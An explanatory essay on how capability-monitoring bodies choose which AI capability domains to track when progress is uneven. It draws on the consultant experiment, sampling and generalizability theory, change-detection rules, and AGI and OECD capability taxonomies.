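# Choosing which AI capabilities to monitor when progress is uneven

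## What a capability domain is and why uneven progress makes the choice matter

Capability monitoring means repeatedly measuring what AI systems can do, so that governments, companies and the public learn of important changes early enough to respond. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do this work, as do independent research groups and the companies that build the systems. Someone has to write a good test for each kind of ability, run it on every new system and replace it when it is no longer useful, so a monitoring body can usually keep up with only a handful of areas. There are far more to choose from. According to *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), the US government's O*NET database of occupations has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart, ESCO, has about 14,000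 skills.

The choice of which capabilities to monitor matters because AI systems improve at different rates in different areas. If they improved at everything at the same pace, any few areas could stand in for the rest. A body that monitors only coding, mathematics and biology has no way to notice a jump in persuasion, and may learn of it only after someone has used it.

### The basic terms

A capability domain is a group of tasks that monitors treat as one unit. In coding, for example, fixing a bug and writing a new program are different tasks, but it usually makes sense to report on them together. People draw the boundaries between domains differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides general intelligence into ten domains based on a psychological theory of human cognition, while many existing tests are organized around practical skills such as writing or arithmetic.

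An indicator is a measurement that monitors repeat to tell whether a capability is advancing. For coding, it might be the share of a fixed list of software bugs that the best available system repairs, recorded every three months. A domain is instrumented if it has at least one indicator that somebody keeps up to date. Coding is clearly instrumented, but emotional intelligence mostly is not. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists it among the functions that current tests largely leave out, along with lifelong learning and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

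Most indicators rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One example is AIME 2025, the fifteen questions of an American mathematics competition for school students, with one point for each correct answer. A benchmark stops being useful when it is saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If three leading systems each get 14 or 15 questions right on AIME, a far stronger system can still get only 15, so the indicator stops rising while the capability keeps growing.

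Some researchers therefore prefer to measure a time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The scale has no upper limit, but testing the strongest systems still requires tasks that are long enough.

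A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a specific serious harm. For example, an attacker might use an AI system to find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power grid and write code to exploit it, then cut off the electricity before the operator can fix the flaw. Each step depends on an ability that a monitor could test.

### Jaggedness and the consultant experiment

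Researchers use "jaggedness" to mean that an AI system's abilities are uneven compared with the human pattern. Under the definition Morris and colleagues use, a system is smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of the human population, and jagged only to the extent that they differ. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a 2025 talk by Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives an example. The leading models of late 2024 correctly answered about half the questions on a benchmark of PhD-level science, but had trouble telling whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

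In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning needed little computation compared with low-level perception, so machines could excel at tasks people find hard while failing at tasks people find effortless. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment with management consultants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below managerial rank, who worked with or without OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable model available in June 2023. The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and Harvard's D^3, in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), dates its journal publication to March 2026. (The related phrase "jagged intelligence" has a separate origin: *Where Does Jagged Competence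 Come From?* (2026) notes that the economist Joshua Gans credits it to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.)

Senior professionals at the firm designed two sets of tasks to resemble ordinary assignments. One group of 385 consultants worked through 18 tasks on conceiving and developing a new product, all within GPT-4's abilities. The other 373 had to solve a business problem using quantitative data and interviews with customers and company staff, which the researchers chose because it was outside those abilities. Every consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

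| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business problem: share with a correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the product tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Their quality scores were 30 to 34% higher, somewhat below the "as much as 40%" that MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives. On the business problem, consultants with AI were less likely to reach a correct solution. The article's abstract gives the drop as 19%, but the averages in the table show a fall of about 19 percentage points, from 84% to roughly 65%. Even so, their answers scored higher for coherence.

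The result for hard tasks rests on a single problem, which the researchers chose expecting GPT-4 to do badly on it. The experiment therefore shows that the unevenness exists but does not measure how much of consulting work it affects. It also tested people using a model, so part of the loss reflects consultants who trusted the output too much. For monitoring, the most important finding is that even specialists doing familiar work could not easily tell which tasks GPT-4 would handle well. How hard a task seems to a person is thus a poor guide to whether an AI system can do it, and a monitor cannot safely rely on that intuition for domains it does not measure.

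The experiment's picture of what AI can and can't do is out of date. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave basic mathematics as an example of something that was surprisingly hard for some language models. In December 2025, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of that study, wrote in *The Shape of AI*, on One Useful Thing, that models had become very good at difficult mathematics, but that their memory, the ability to learn new tasks and retain them, had improved very little.

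Writers also use "jaggedness" for unevenness on other scales. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects examples in which larger models do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, or accuracy falls when a model spends more computation on a question. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) looks at similar questions within one domain, where a small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a confident error. A domain's average score can hide these errors. For choosing which domains to monitor, though, the relevant unevenness is between domains.

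### Level and speed

AI capabilities can be uneven across domains in their current level or in how fast they are improving. For example, AI systems might be better at mathematics than at visual puzzles but improving faster at visual puzzles. People often confuse level with speed, but a system can be strong in a domain where progress has nearly stopped and weak in one where progress is rapid.

Morris and colleagues give a worked example that separates the two, though they built it for another purpose. They express a model's score as its distance from the human average in human standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). On AIME 2025, the human average is 6.24 points out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles,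 the same model scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles.

Both models were stronger in mathematics than in visual puzzles, but the weaker domain improved about five times as much, by 1.49 standard deviations compared with 0.30 in mathematics. An observer who ranked domains by level would have put mathematics first and missed the larger gain. Morris and colleagues' single-number measure of jaggedness fell from the earlier model to the later one because the weaker domain was catching up.

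Comparing these speeds requires care because AIME scores have a ceiling. A perfect paper comes to 2.50 on this scale, so no model could have gained more than 0.51 over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whatever its real mathematical ability. Part of the apparent slowness is due to this limit. The human groups also differ, since Morris and colleagues treat the average score in the competition as an expert score. They present the figures to illustrate their method and do not endorse either benchmark. For monitors, a measured speed becomes less reliable as scores approach the test's maximum.

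Monitoring for warning depends mainly on speed because the purpose of a warning is to leave time to act. In the simplest case, where progress is steady,

warning time = (dangerous level − present level) ÷ gain per year.

Suppose, with invented figures, that harm becomes possible at a score of 90. An AI system that scores 80 in chemistry and gains 2 points a year will reach 90 in five years. If the same system scores 30 in persuasion and gains 40 points a year, it will reach 90 in eighteen months. Both the level and the rate of progress matter, and a monitor who looked only at levels would prepare for chemistry first. Morris and colleagues apply the same reasoning to policy. They argue that an unforeseen surge in automated discovery of software flaws could compromise power grids or banks before defences mature, and that knowing which capabilities are growing fastest gives governments time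 to strengthen the exposed sectors. Toner likewise recommends paying attention to the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them.

How fast a domain appears to progress also depends on whether one looks at the best or the worst results. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that people who judge AI by its worst results see slow progress, since every model so far makes basic mistakes, while people who judge it by its best results see fast progress. By the time the worst results match human ability, the best will be far beyond it, so Coey regards worst-case performance as a lagging indicator. For many threats this seems right, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. But monitoring should still focus on the worst results where a single failure can cause harm, as with a chatbot that talks to vulnerable people.

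Past rates of progress can mislead too. Mollick argues in One Useful Thing that a single weakness often holds back a whole area of work, which can then improve suddenly once a developer fixes it. In his example, language models could already summarise a source and plan a slide presentation, but poor image generation limited the results until Google released a much better image model, Nano Banana Pro. Mollick relies on his own experience with the products rather than measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. A flat trend line therefore gives only limited reassurance when one missing ability explains it.

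Domains that nobody measures may mostly be slow ones, but the lack of measurement is not itself evidence of this, because nobody can observe a stall in a domain without an indicator. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that progress concentrates where training data and evaluation metrics are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce, which would make unmeasured domains mostly slow. Toner makes a related point about reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. It works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which helps to explain the rapid gains in mathematics and coding. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that language models have also acquired abilities that their developers did not set out to give them.

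Others expect the unevenness to disappear once AI systems can do AI research and repair their own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues accept that it may be temporary. Toner replies that the uneven period matters even if it ends, because societies have to live through the years in which some capabilities have arrived and others have not. That reply seems sufficient for monitoring, which is concerned with exactly those years.

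### Three questions and two rules

Anyone setting up a monitoring programme therefore has to decide how many domains to track, which ones, and what rule to use to choose them. In practice the rule comes first, because it largely determines the other two. Two rules are most common.

Stratified selection means dividing all domains into groups, such as language, reasoning, social skills and physical tasks, and choosing at least one domain from each. The aim is to cover every large area, so that a jump in an unexpected domain is more likely to be detected.

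Choosing domains by threat model means starting from particular harms and picking the domains that the steps towards those harms depend on. The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers broadly take this approach in covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

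## How many domains to track: what sampling theory says

Under either rule, a monitor must still decide how many domains to track. The natural baseline is to pick domains at random, knowing nothing about them, because any deliberate rule should do better. The model below uses invented inputs to illustrate which quantities matter and roughly how much. It cannot predict how any real domain will grow.

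### A model with twenty domains

Suppose AI capabilities divide into N domains and each has a growth rate, such as the number of times its time horizon doubles in a year. In any given year a domain's rate departs from the long-run average by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and so with variance σ². Some of that variance comes from causes that speed up or slow down every domain at once, such as the computing power that developers spend on training. The rest comes from causes particular to one domain, such as a new set of training data. Call the shared fraction of the variance ρ. Then

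growth rate of domain i = average + σ√ρ × Z + σ√(1−ρ) × Zᵢ

Here Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) shared by all domains, and Zᵢ is a separate draw for each domain. The domains move independently when ρ = 0 and all grow at the same rate when ρ = 1.

Suppose the monitor picks m of the N domains at random. Because the pick doesn't depend on growth, the fastest domain has the same m/N chance of being included as any other, so the monitor misses it with probability 1 − m/N. This probability doesn't depend on the shared fraction ρ. Even if the domains grow at almost the same rate, one is still slightly faster, and a random pick is no more likely to include it.

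What ρ changes is the cost of a miss. A natural measure of the cost is the gap between the growth rate of the fastest domain and that of the fastest domain in the monitor's sample. The average and the shared draw Z raise both rates equally, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. That leaves

expected gap = σ√(1−ρ) × (E_N − E_m)

where E_n is the average value of the highest of n standard normal draws. A University of Washington table, *Expected values of normal order statistics*, gives E₂₀ = 1.87, E₁₀ = 1.54 and E₅ = 1.16. For twenty domains the formulas give the following.

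| Domains watched (of 20) | Chance of missing the fastest | Expected gap, ρ = 0 | Expected gap, ρ = 0.5 | Expected gap, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.30σ | 0.92σ | 0.65σ |
| 5 | 75% | 0.70σ | 0.50σ | 0.35σ |
| 8 | 60% | 0.44σ | 0.31σ | 0.22σ |
| 10 | 50% | 0.33σ | 0.23σ | 0.16σ |
| 15 | 25% | 0.13σ | 0.09σ | 0.07σ |

These average gaps include cases in which the monitor tracks the fastest domain and the gap is zero. When the monitor misses that domain, the average gap is larger. With five domains and ρ = 0, it is 0.70σ ÷ 0.75, or 0.94σ. If σ is one doubling a year, the fastest domain's growth factor after a year is about 1.9 times that of the fastest tracked domain.

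The number of domains to track depends on whether the monitor wants to include the single fastest domain or keep the expected gap small. Including the fastest domain with 90% probability takes 18 of the 20, whatever ρ is. Keeping the expected gap to about half a standard deviation takes far fewer: eight domains if ρ is 0, five if it is 0.5, four if it is 0.75 and two if it is 0.9. The gap seems the more sensible target for warning, since missing the fastest domain matters little if the monitor tracks the second-fastest and it is nearly as fast. The number needed then depends on ρ, for which the nearest available evidence is correlations between benchmark scores. These mostly reflect how strong systems are across domains and are weaker evidence of how fast each domain is growing.

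The first few domains also bring most of the benefit. At ρ = 0, going from two domains to five cuts the expected gap by 0.60σ, while going from ten to fifteen cuts it by only 0.20σ.

### Domains as a sample

Psychologists who design tests have the same difficulty, because an examiner can ask only a few of the questions that would show what a person knows. Domain-sampling theory treats the questions on a test as a sample from a much larger set of similar questions, and the score as an estimate of how the person would do on the whole set. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, calls that larger set a behaviour domain. For someone monitoring AI, a domain in this sense corresponds to the full list of capabilities from which they select the ones to track.

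The American psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues built generalizability theory on this idea. In 1963 Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser recast the reliability of a test as how well one can generalise from one observation to a universe of observations. The observations did not have to be equivalent, provided the examiner had drawn them at random. The older theory of Charles Spearman and William Brown was stricter, and in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) Cronbach and colleagues thought it too tidy to describe "the perverse behavior of real data".

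Their 1972 book defines a "universe score" as, roughly, "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". An actual score differs from it for several reasons at once, including the choice of questions, the examiner and the day. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, a review for the RAND Corporation, explain how to separate these sources. A first study, which the theory calls a G study, estimates how much variance each source contributes. A second, the D study, uses those estimates to design the measurement that someone will base a decision on. When the purpose is to compare people, the error from a source shrinks in proportion to the number of examples the tester samples from it:

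error variance = (variance from that source) ÷ (number sampled)

A study of 20 disaster survivors shows how this guides the design. Two interviewers questioned each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for signs of psychiatric harm. On the anxiety scale, real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Interviewers' inconsistency from one survivor to another added 1.82, raters' inconsistency added only 0.27, and unexplained error added 1.58. The generalizability coefficient, the share of score variance that reflects real differences, was 1.84 ÷ (1.84 + 1.82 + 0.27 + 1.58) = 0.33 for one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 for two of each. On a limited budget, adding a second interviewer would help more than adding a second rater, since it would raise the coefficient to 0.48 rather than 0.40. With a single interviewer, the coefficient would not exceed about 0.50 no matter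 how many raters scored the interviews.

An AI monitor has the same choice between asking more questions per domain and covering more domains. Suppose the monitor wants to estimate a system's average ability across all domains, and that the variance is 1 between domains and 10 between questions within a domain (both figures are invented). Five domains with 100 questions each give an error variance of 1/5 + 10/500, or 0.22. Asking ten times as many questions in the same five domains reduces it only to 0.20. Spreading the original 500 questions over ten domains reduces it to 0.12. Beyond a fairly small number of questions per domain, adding domains reduces the error more than adding questions to each one.

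Researchers found a similar ceiling when they applied the theory to AI benchmarks in which a second AI model, the judge, grades the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that when the AI system is the thing being measured, running more questions does not reduce one component of the error. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, adding distinct prompts always reduces the total variance, but that differences in how severely the judges grade made up more than 94% of the variance in the standard set-up. Adding prompts while keeping the same judge does not reduce that part.

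Shavelson and Webb call the estimates of these variances the theory's "Achilles heel" because they are unstable at ordinary sample sizes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports an example from six leading models and four safety benchmarks. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the software wrapped around the model explained 0.5%. The generalizability coefficient for a single combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which covers almost the whole range from useless to very good. The interval is probably so wide because six models and four benchmarks are few to generalise from, since the study had plenty of data within them (60,112 scored evaluations). Capability scores may behave better than safety scores, but a monitor estimating ρ from a handful of domains should expect an interval about as wide.

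The precedent is also limited because generalizability theory was built to estimate an average, while someone monitoring for surprises needs to find the extreme. Ten well-chosen domains can give an accurate average while an untracked eleventh grows three times as fast. The theory supports tracking more domains over testing each one in more depth, but the size of a possible surprise has to be estimated with the gap formula.

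### What groups add

Rajaratnam, Cronbach and Gleser (1965), in *Generalizability of Stratified-Parallel Tests*, found two existing models of a test "unduly restrictive and unrealistic". One assumed that the parts of a test were strictly equivalent, and the other that they were a random sample from a universe of possible parts. The paper proposed a third model, in which the test writer divides the material into strata and samples questions from each. Stratified selection of capability domains follows the same logic.

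To add it to the model, put the twenty domains into five groups of four and suppose that group membership explains a share s of the domain-specific variance. The monitor watches one domain from each group and uses it as a proxy for the other three. The error in doing so is the difference between two growth rates. For two domains picked without regard to groups (and unrelated apart from the shared part), the variance of that difference is 2(1−ρ)σ², because each contributes its own (1−ρ)σ². For two domains in the same group the group's part cancels as well, and the variance falls to

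2(1−s)(1−ρ)σ²

With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the typical error drops from 1.0σ to 0.71σ. With s = 0.8 it drops to 0.45σ.

Stratification doesn't change the chance of including the fastest domain. If the monitor picks one domain at random from each group of four, every domain has a one-in-four chance of selection, so the miss probability is still 75%. Stratification does reduce the gap a little. In the extreme case where all the domains in a group grow at the same rate (s = 1), picking one from each group always includes a domain growing as fast as any, so the gap is zero, compared with an average of 0.22σ√(1−ρ) for a purely random five. At s = 0.5, a rougher calculation gives a reduction of only about 0.05σ√(1−ρ).

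The better argument for using groups is that they prevent blind spots. If five domains are picked at random, any particular group has a 28% chance of having no watched domain, and all five groups are covered less than 7% of the time. A monitor who watches persuasion can at least guess about negotiation, which is also in the social-skills group, and the formula describes the error in that guess.

If the groups reflect human school subjects but AI growth follows some other pattern, s may be close to zero and the proxies useless for guessing, although with equal groups the monitor does no worse than with a random draw. *Test Scores as Samples*, a chapter in *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory*, argues that generalising from a test to a behaviour domain relies on implicit causal assumptions. Here the assumption is that something common to a group, such as a training method that suits all its tasks,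 makes performance in its domains rise together. When developers change the method, last year's value of s may no longer hold.

### Rotating the panel

A monitor can also spread a fixed budget over time. Suppose the budget covers tests in eight domains each quarter. One plan is to test five domains every quarter and rotate through the remaining fifteen, three at a time. Each of the fifteen is then tested once every five quarters, or 15 months. If a surge begins at a random moment in one of them, the average wait until its next test is 7.5 months, and the longest is 15.

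A capability that doubles every four months doubles nearly twice in 7.5 months. A system that could handle two-hour tasks when the surge began would handle tasks of more than seven hours by the time anyone tested it. In the worst case, the capability would double almost four times, and the tasks would be about 27 hours long. Annual cycles like this suit fields that change slowly, but they look too slow here.

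The five permanent places are the reason for much of the delay. If all eight places rotated through all twenty domains, each domain would come up twice in five quarters and the average wait would be about 3.9 months. Permanent domains have an average wait of only 1.5 months, but there are just five of them. The mixed plan gives a shorter average wait only if the chance that the surge comes in one of the five permanent domains is more than 60%, when five domains out of twenty would have a 25% chance by luck. A monitor who believes that strongly in its permanent list may be right. It should be able to say why, and the belief needs to be about where growth will come, since a domain can be dangerous and slow. (Longer unbroken records are a separate reason for keeping some domains permanent.)

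Statisticians study a more flexible version of rotation under the name quickest change detection, where the aim is to notice a change in a stream of data as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare. Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer (2024), in *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data*, analyse a case in which an observer can sample only some of the sources at a time. With one source at a time, the rule runs as follows:

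1. Start with the first source and keep a running total of evidence. Each reading adds to the total if it looks more like the changed state than the normal one, and subtracts if it looks less like it.
2. While the total is above zero and below an alarm threshold, stay with the same source.
3. When the total falls to zero or below, move to the next source and start again.
4. When the total reaches the threshold, raise the alarm.

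The observer thus leaves quiet sources quickly and stays with a suspicious one. Likewise, a monitor should keep tracking a domain with an odd jump next quarter, even if the schedule would rotate it out.

Making false alarms rarer also delays true alarms. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that a threshold of log γ keeps the average time to a false alarm at γ readings or more. Allowing one false alarm in ten years of quarterly readings means γ = 40 and a threshold of about 3.7. The average number of readings before a true alarm is then at least roughly log γ divided by the information in each reading. For normally distributed noise, that information is half the square of the change, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A surge that raises quarterly growth by two standard deviations needs about two readings, while a surge of one standard deviation needs seven or more, which is nearly two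 years. These are rough figures because the formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, but they suggest that noisy tests can delay detection more than a slow rotation does.

Chaudhuri and colleagues show that their rule is close to the best possible, but only under conditions that capability monitoring does not meet. The main one is that the observer knows in advance what the data will look like after the change, and nobody knows this about a capability surge. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) handles a shift of unknown size by having the observer explore at random, often at first and gradually less. A rule that stays with suspicious sources can also get stuck on one of them. Halme and Koivunen's review of the field, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), describes a simple remedy. At each step, a small constant is added to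 the score of every source the observer does not look at, so that the observer eventually checks neglected sources. Small positive constants did better in experiments than none, though there is no straightforward way to find the best value.

Rotation has two practical drawbacks that these models leave out. First, the monitor still has to build and maintain tests for all twenty domains, so rotation reduces only the work of running them. Second, one reading shows a domain's level, but measuring its growth rate takes two. The monitor can get the second reading by running the new test on older systems, if their developers still make them available. Otherwise, the first growth rate for a rotating domain comes a full cycle after its first reading, which is 15 months in the plan above.

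### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, growth rates follow a bell curve. Real growth could have a heavier upper tail, with most domains bunched together and occasionally one far ahead. The miss probability would stay the same, since it depends only on the random pick, but the gap would grow. If the domain-specific parts follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the expected gap with five of twenty domains at ρ = 0 is 1.31σ, against 0.70σ for the bell curve. With ten domains it is 0.67σ, about twice the bell-curve figure. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, a standard heavy-tailed curve, the gap with five domains is about 1.5σ.

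The calculation fails for still more extreme distributions. The highest of several draws has a finite average whenever the distribution has a mean, a known result that *Optimal moment inequalities for order statistics from nonnegative random variables* (2018) restates. If the distribution has a mean but infinite variance, the expected gap is finite but can't be measured in units of σ. Without a mean, the expected gap has no finite value. Twenty domains over a few years provide too little data to tell which distribution applies, so it is sensible to treat the bell-curve gaps as the low end and to prefer breadth somewhat more strongly than the table implies.

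The second assumption is that there is a list of N domains to sample from, and nobody agrees on one. The miss probability is very sensitive to this choice. Tracking five domains out of twenty misses the fastest 75% of the time, while tracking five of the 232 work activities in O*NET misses it 98% of the time, although only the way of dividing up the world has changed. The expected gap between the fastest domain overall and the fastest one tracked is less sensitive. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates the expected maximum of n standard normal draws as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 2.79 for 232. With five domains tracked, the expected gap rises from 0.70σ to 1.63σ as the number of domains rises almost twelvefold. This probably overstates the change, because finely divided domains overlap and are more alike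 than the model allows. A monitor should be wary of any claim to cover "half of all domains", because that share depends on how someone drew the boundaries.

McDonald also questions the idea of a random draw. Test writers write questions rather than drawing them from an existing stock, and he conjectures that they tend to write the best ones first, so that later questions fit the domain less clearly and begin to form sub-domains of their own. He adds that it may be unclear what belongs to the larger set, or whether anyone could write even one more question for it. His example is a test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies, which has no possible tenth question. Capability lists seem to grow in a similar way. People add the obvious and easily tested domains first, and the awkward ones later or never. The watched domains are then far from a random sample, and 1 − m/N could be wrong in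 either direction. It is too pessimistic if developers improve fastest at whatever has good tests, because the watched domains are then more likely than average to include the fastest one. If the surprise comes from something that nobody found easy to test, it is too optimistic. Similarly, a list built from threats beats chance only if its domains are more likely than average to include the fast ones.

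Domains that do not exist yet are the hardest to monitor. A few years ago, no list could have included an ability that arose only with a new kind of system. If a list has twenty domains, there are five more that nobody has thought of, and each of the twenty-five is equally likely to be the fastest-improving, then watching ten misses the fastest 60% of the time instead of 50%. Watching all twenty still misses it 20% of the time. Neither a bigger budget nor a faster rotation removes that 20%, because both work only on domains that someone has named. Usage data can help estimate how many types of task remain unseen. A monitor can also keep one or two places in the panel open for new abilities that users or researchers report, so that these don't have to wait for the next revision of the list.

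## Ways of dividing AI capability into domains

The chance of missing the fastest-improving domain depends on how many domains there are, and that number depends on who draws up the list. Some lists are based on human mental abilities, and others on the abilities that jobs require, on occupations or on possible harms. This choice determines which capabilities a monitor using the list can notice.

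Morris and colleagues describe three frameworks. The cognitive framework lists abilities that psychologists study, such as reasoning and memory. The practical-skills framework lists skills people recognise from everyday life and work, such as writing, coding and creativity. The deployed-impacts framework starts from the tasks people use AI for.

Dividing AI capability by deployed impact is a poor basis for early warning, because people have to adopt a capability before it appears in records of use. Practical skills match many existing benchmarks, so monitoring can start quickly, but a complete list may be too long to use and there may be no principled way to shorten it. Such lists also become outdated as AI changes schools and jobs. Cognitive frameworks are shorter and rest on decades of research, but researchers still need to show that models with good cognitive scores do well on practical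 tasks.

Morris and colleagues also argue that having too few categories can conceal important peaks and dips, while having too many is unwieldy. They favour the ten to twenty top-level categories of the leading cognitive theories. They worry mainly that users will not take in a longer list, for example on a model card (a short public description of an AI model). For a monitor, the upper limit depends more on cost.

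Dividing AI capability into too few domains can hide rapid progress in a single ability. Suppose a domain contains ten abilities, and in one year nine of them improve by 2 points and the tenth by 40. The domain's average rises by 5.8 points, which looks like ordinary progress. If the domain contained only the tenth ability and one of the others, its average would rise by 21 points.

### Abilities of the human mind

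*A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper's ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places broad abilities beneath general intelligence and many narrow abilities beneath those. Psychologists developed the theory through more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well.

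Each domain counts for 10% of the total score. A tester works through a long list of tasks by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. The published scores for two OpenAI models are as follows.

| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
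| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

The gains column is more useful for monitoring than the totals. Reasoning advanced fastest, while long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, did not improve. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so the scale cannot measure any later progress in those two domains.

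The list deliberately leaves out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch, because it is meant to measure the mind and not a system's sensors or moving parts. It also leaves out specialised know-how with economic value, such as writing software, so a monitor who relied on it would see a jump in hacking skill only indirectly, perhaps through better reasoning and planning.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also draws on human psychology but proposes a different set of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text, speech and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones.

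Both lists have ten entries, but they divide capabilities differently. *A Definition of AGI* makes mathematics its own domain, whereas Burnell and colleagues spread it across knowledge, reasoning and problem solving. They put both controlling a robot's body and writing code under generation. They also measure speed in every faculty, while *A Definition of AGI* makes it a separate domain. Someone monitoring "five of ten domains" would therefore be tracking different capabilities depending on the list.

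Burnell and colleagues propose to score systems in three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that the system cannot have seen them in training. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
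3. For each faculty, the researchers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

So far the only published profiles are of hypothetical systems, because good tests for several faculties do not exist. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The percentile scale also cannot show further improvement once a system outperforms everyone in the sample. That matters little for judging whether AI has reached human level, but anyone monitoring the speed of progress would also need the raw task scores.

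### Abilities that people use at work

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wanted categories of AI capability that policymakers could relate to jobs and education. It considered listing work tasks but decided against it. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, and that a single task usually needs several skills that AI may affect in different ways.

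The OECD chose nine human abilities instead. Two of them, manipulation and robotic intelligence, are physical. The others are vision, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (which the OECD combines with critical thinking), and a joint category for knowledge, learning and memory. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built a five-level scale for each ability, and another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. On the language scale, for example, keyword search is at level 1. A level 3 system reliably interprets and produces correct meanings, and a level 5 system could learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data.

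OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 in four domains: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates them at level 2 in the other five, including both physical abilities. Formal tests support some of these ratings, and expert judgement fills the gaps. Language has thousands of tests, whereas creativity has no comprehensive benchmark.

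These levels are hard to compare across domains. Every rating is 2 or 3, which the OECD attributes to building the scales with lower levels for steps AI has already taken and upper levels for steps that remain. A 3 in vision and a 2 in social interaction therefore do not show that vision is ahead by any common measure. Two chapters also differ on the rule for awarding a level. One requires a system to have most aspects of the capability at that level, while the other describes the rating as covering all of them.

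A single rating can also combine very different systems. The OECD rates both GPT-4o, a language model, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 in social interaction. GPT-4o gets this rating for its strong social memory, while AIBO has a body, basic perception and an identity, but weak problem-solving skills. Creativity is rated level 3 partly because of AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system, while the OECD considers language models typical of level 2. Language models could therefore become much more creative without changing the rating.

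Slow updating is a bigger problem for early warning. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that the published ratings left the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 to the next edition. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but its summary still described the indicators as a beta version in July 2026, and newer ratings do not seem to have been published. By then the ratings were twenty months old, long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to double five times.

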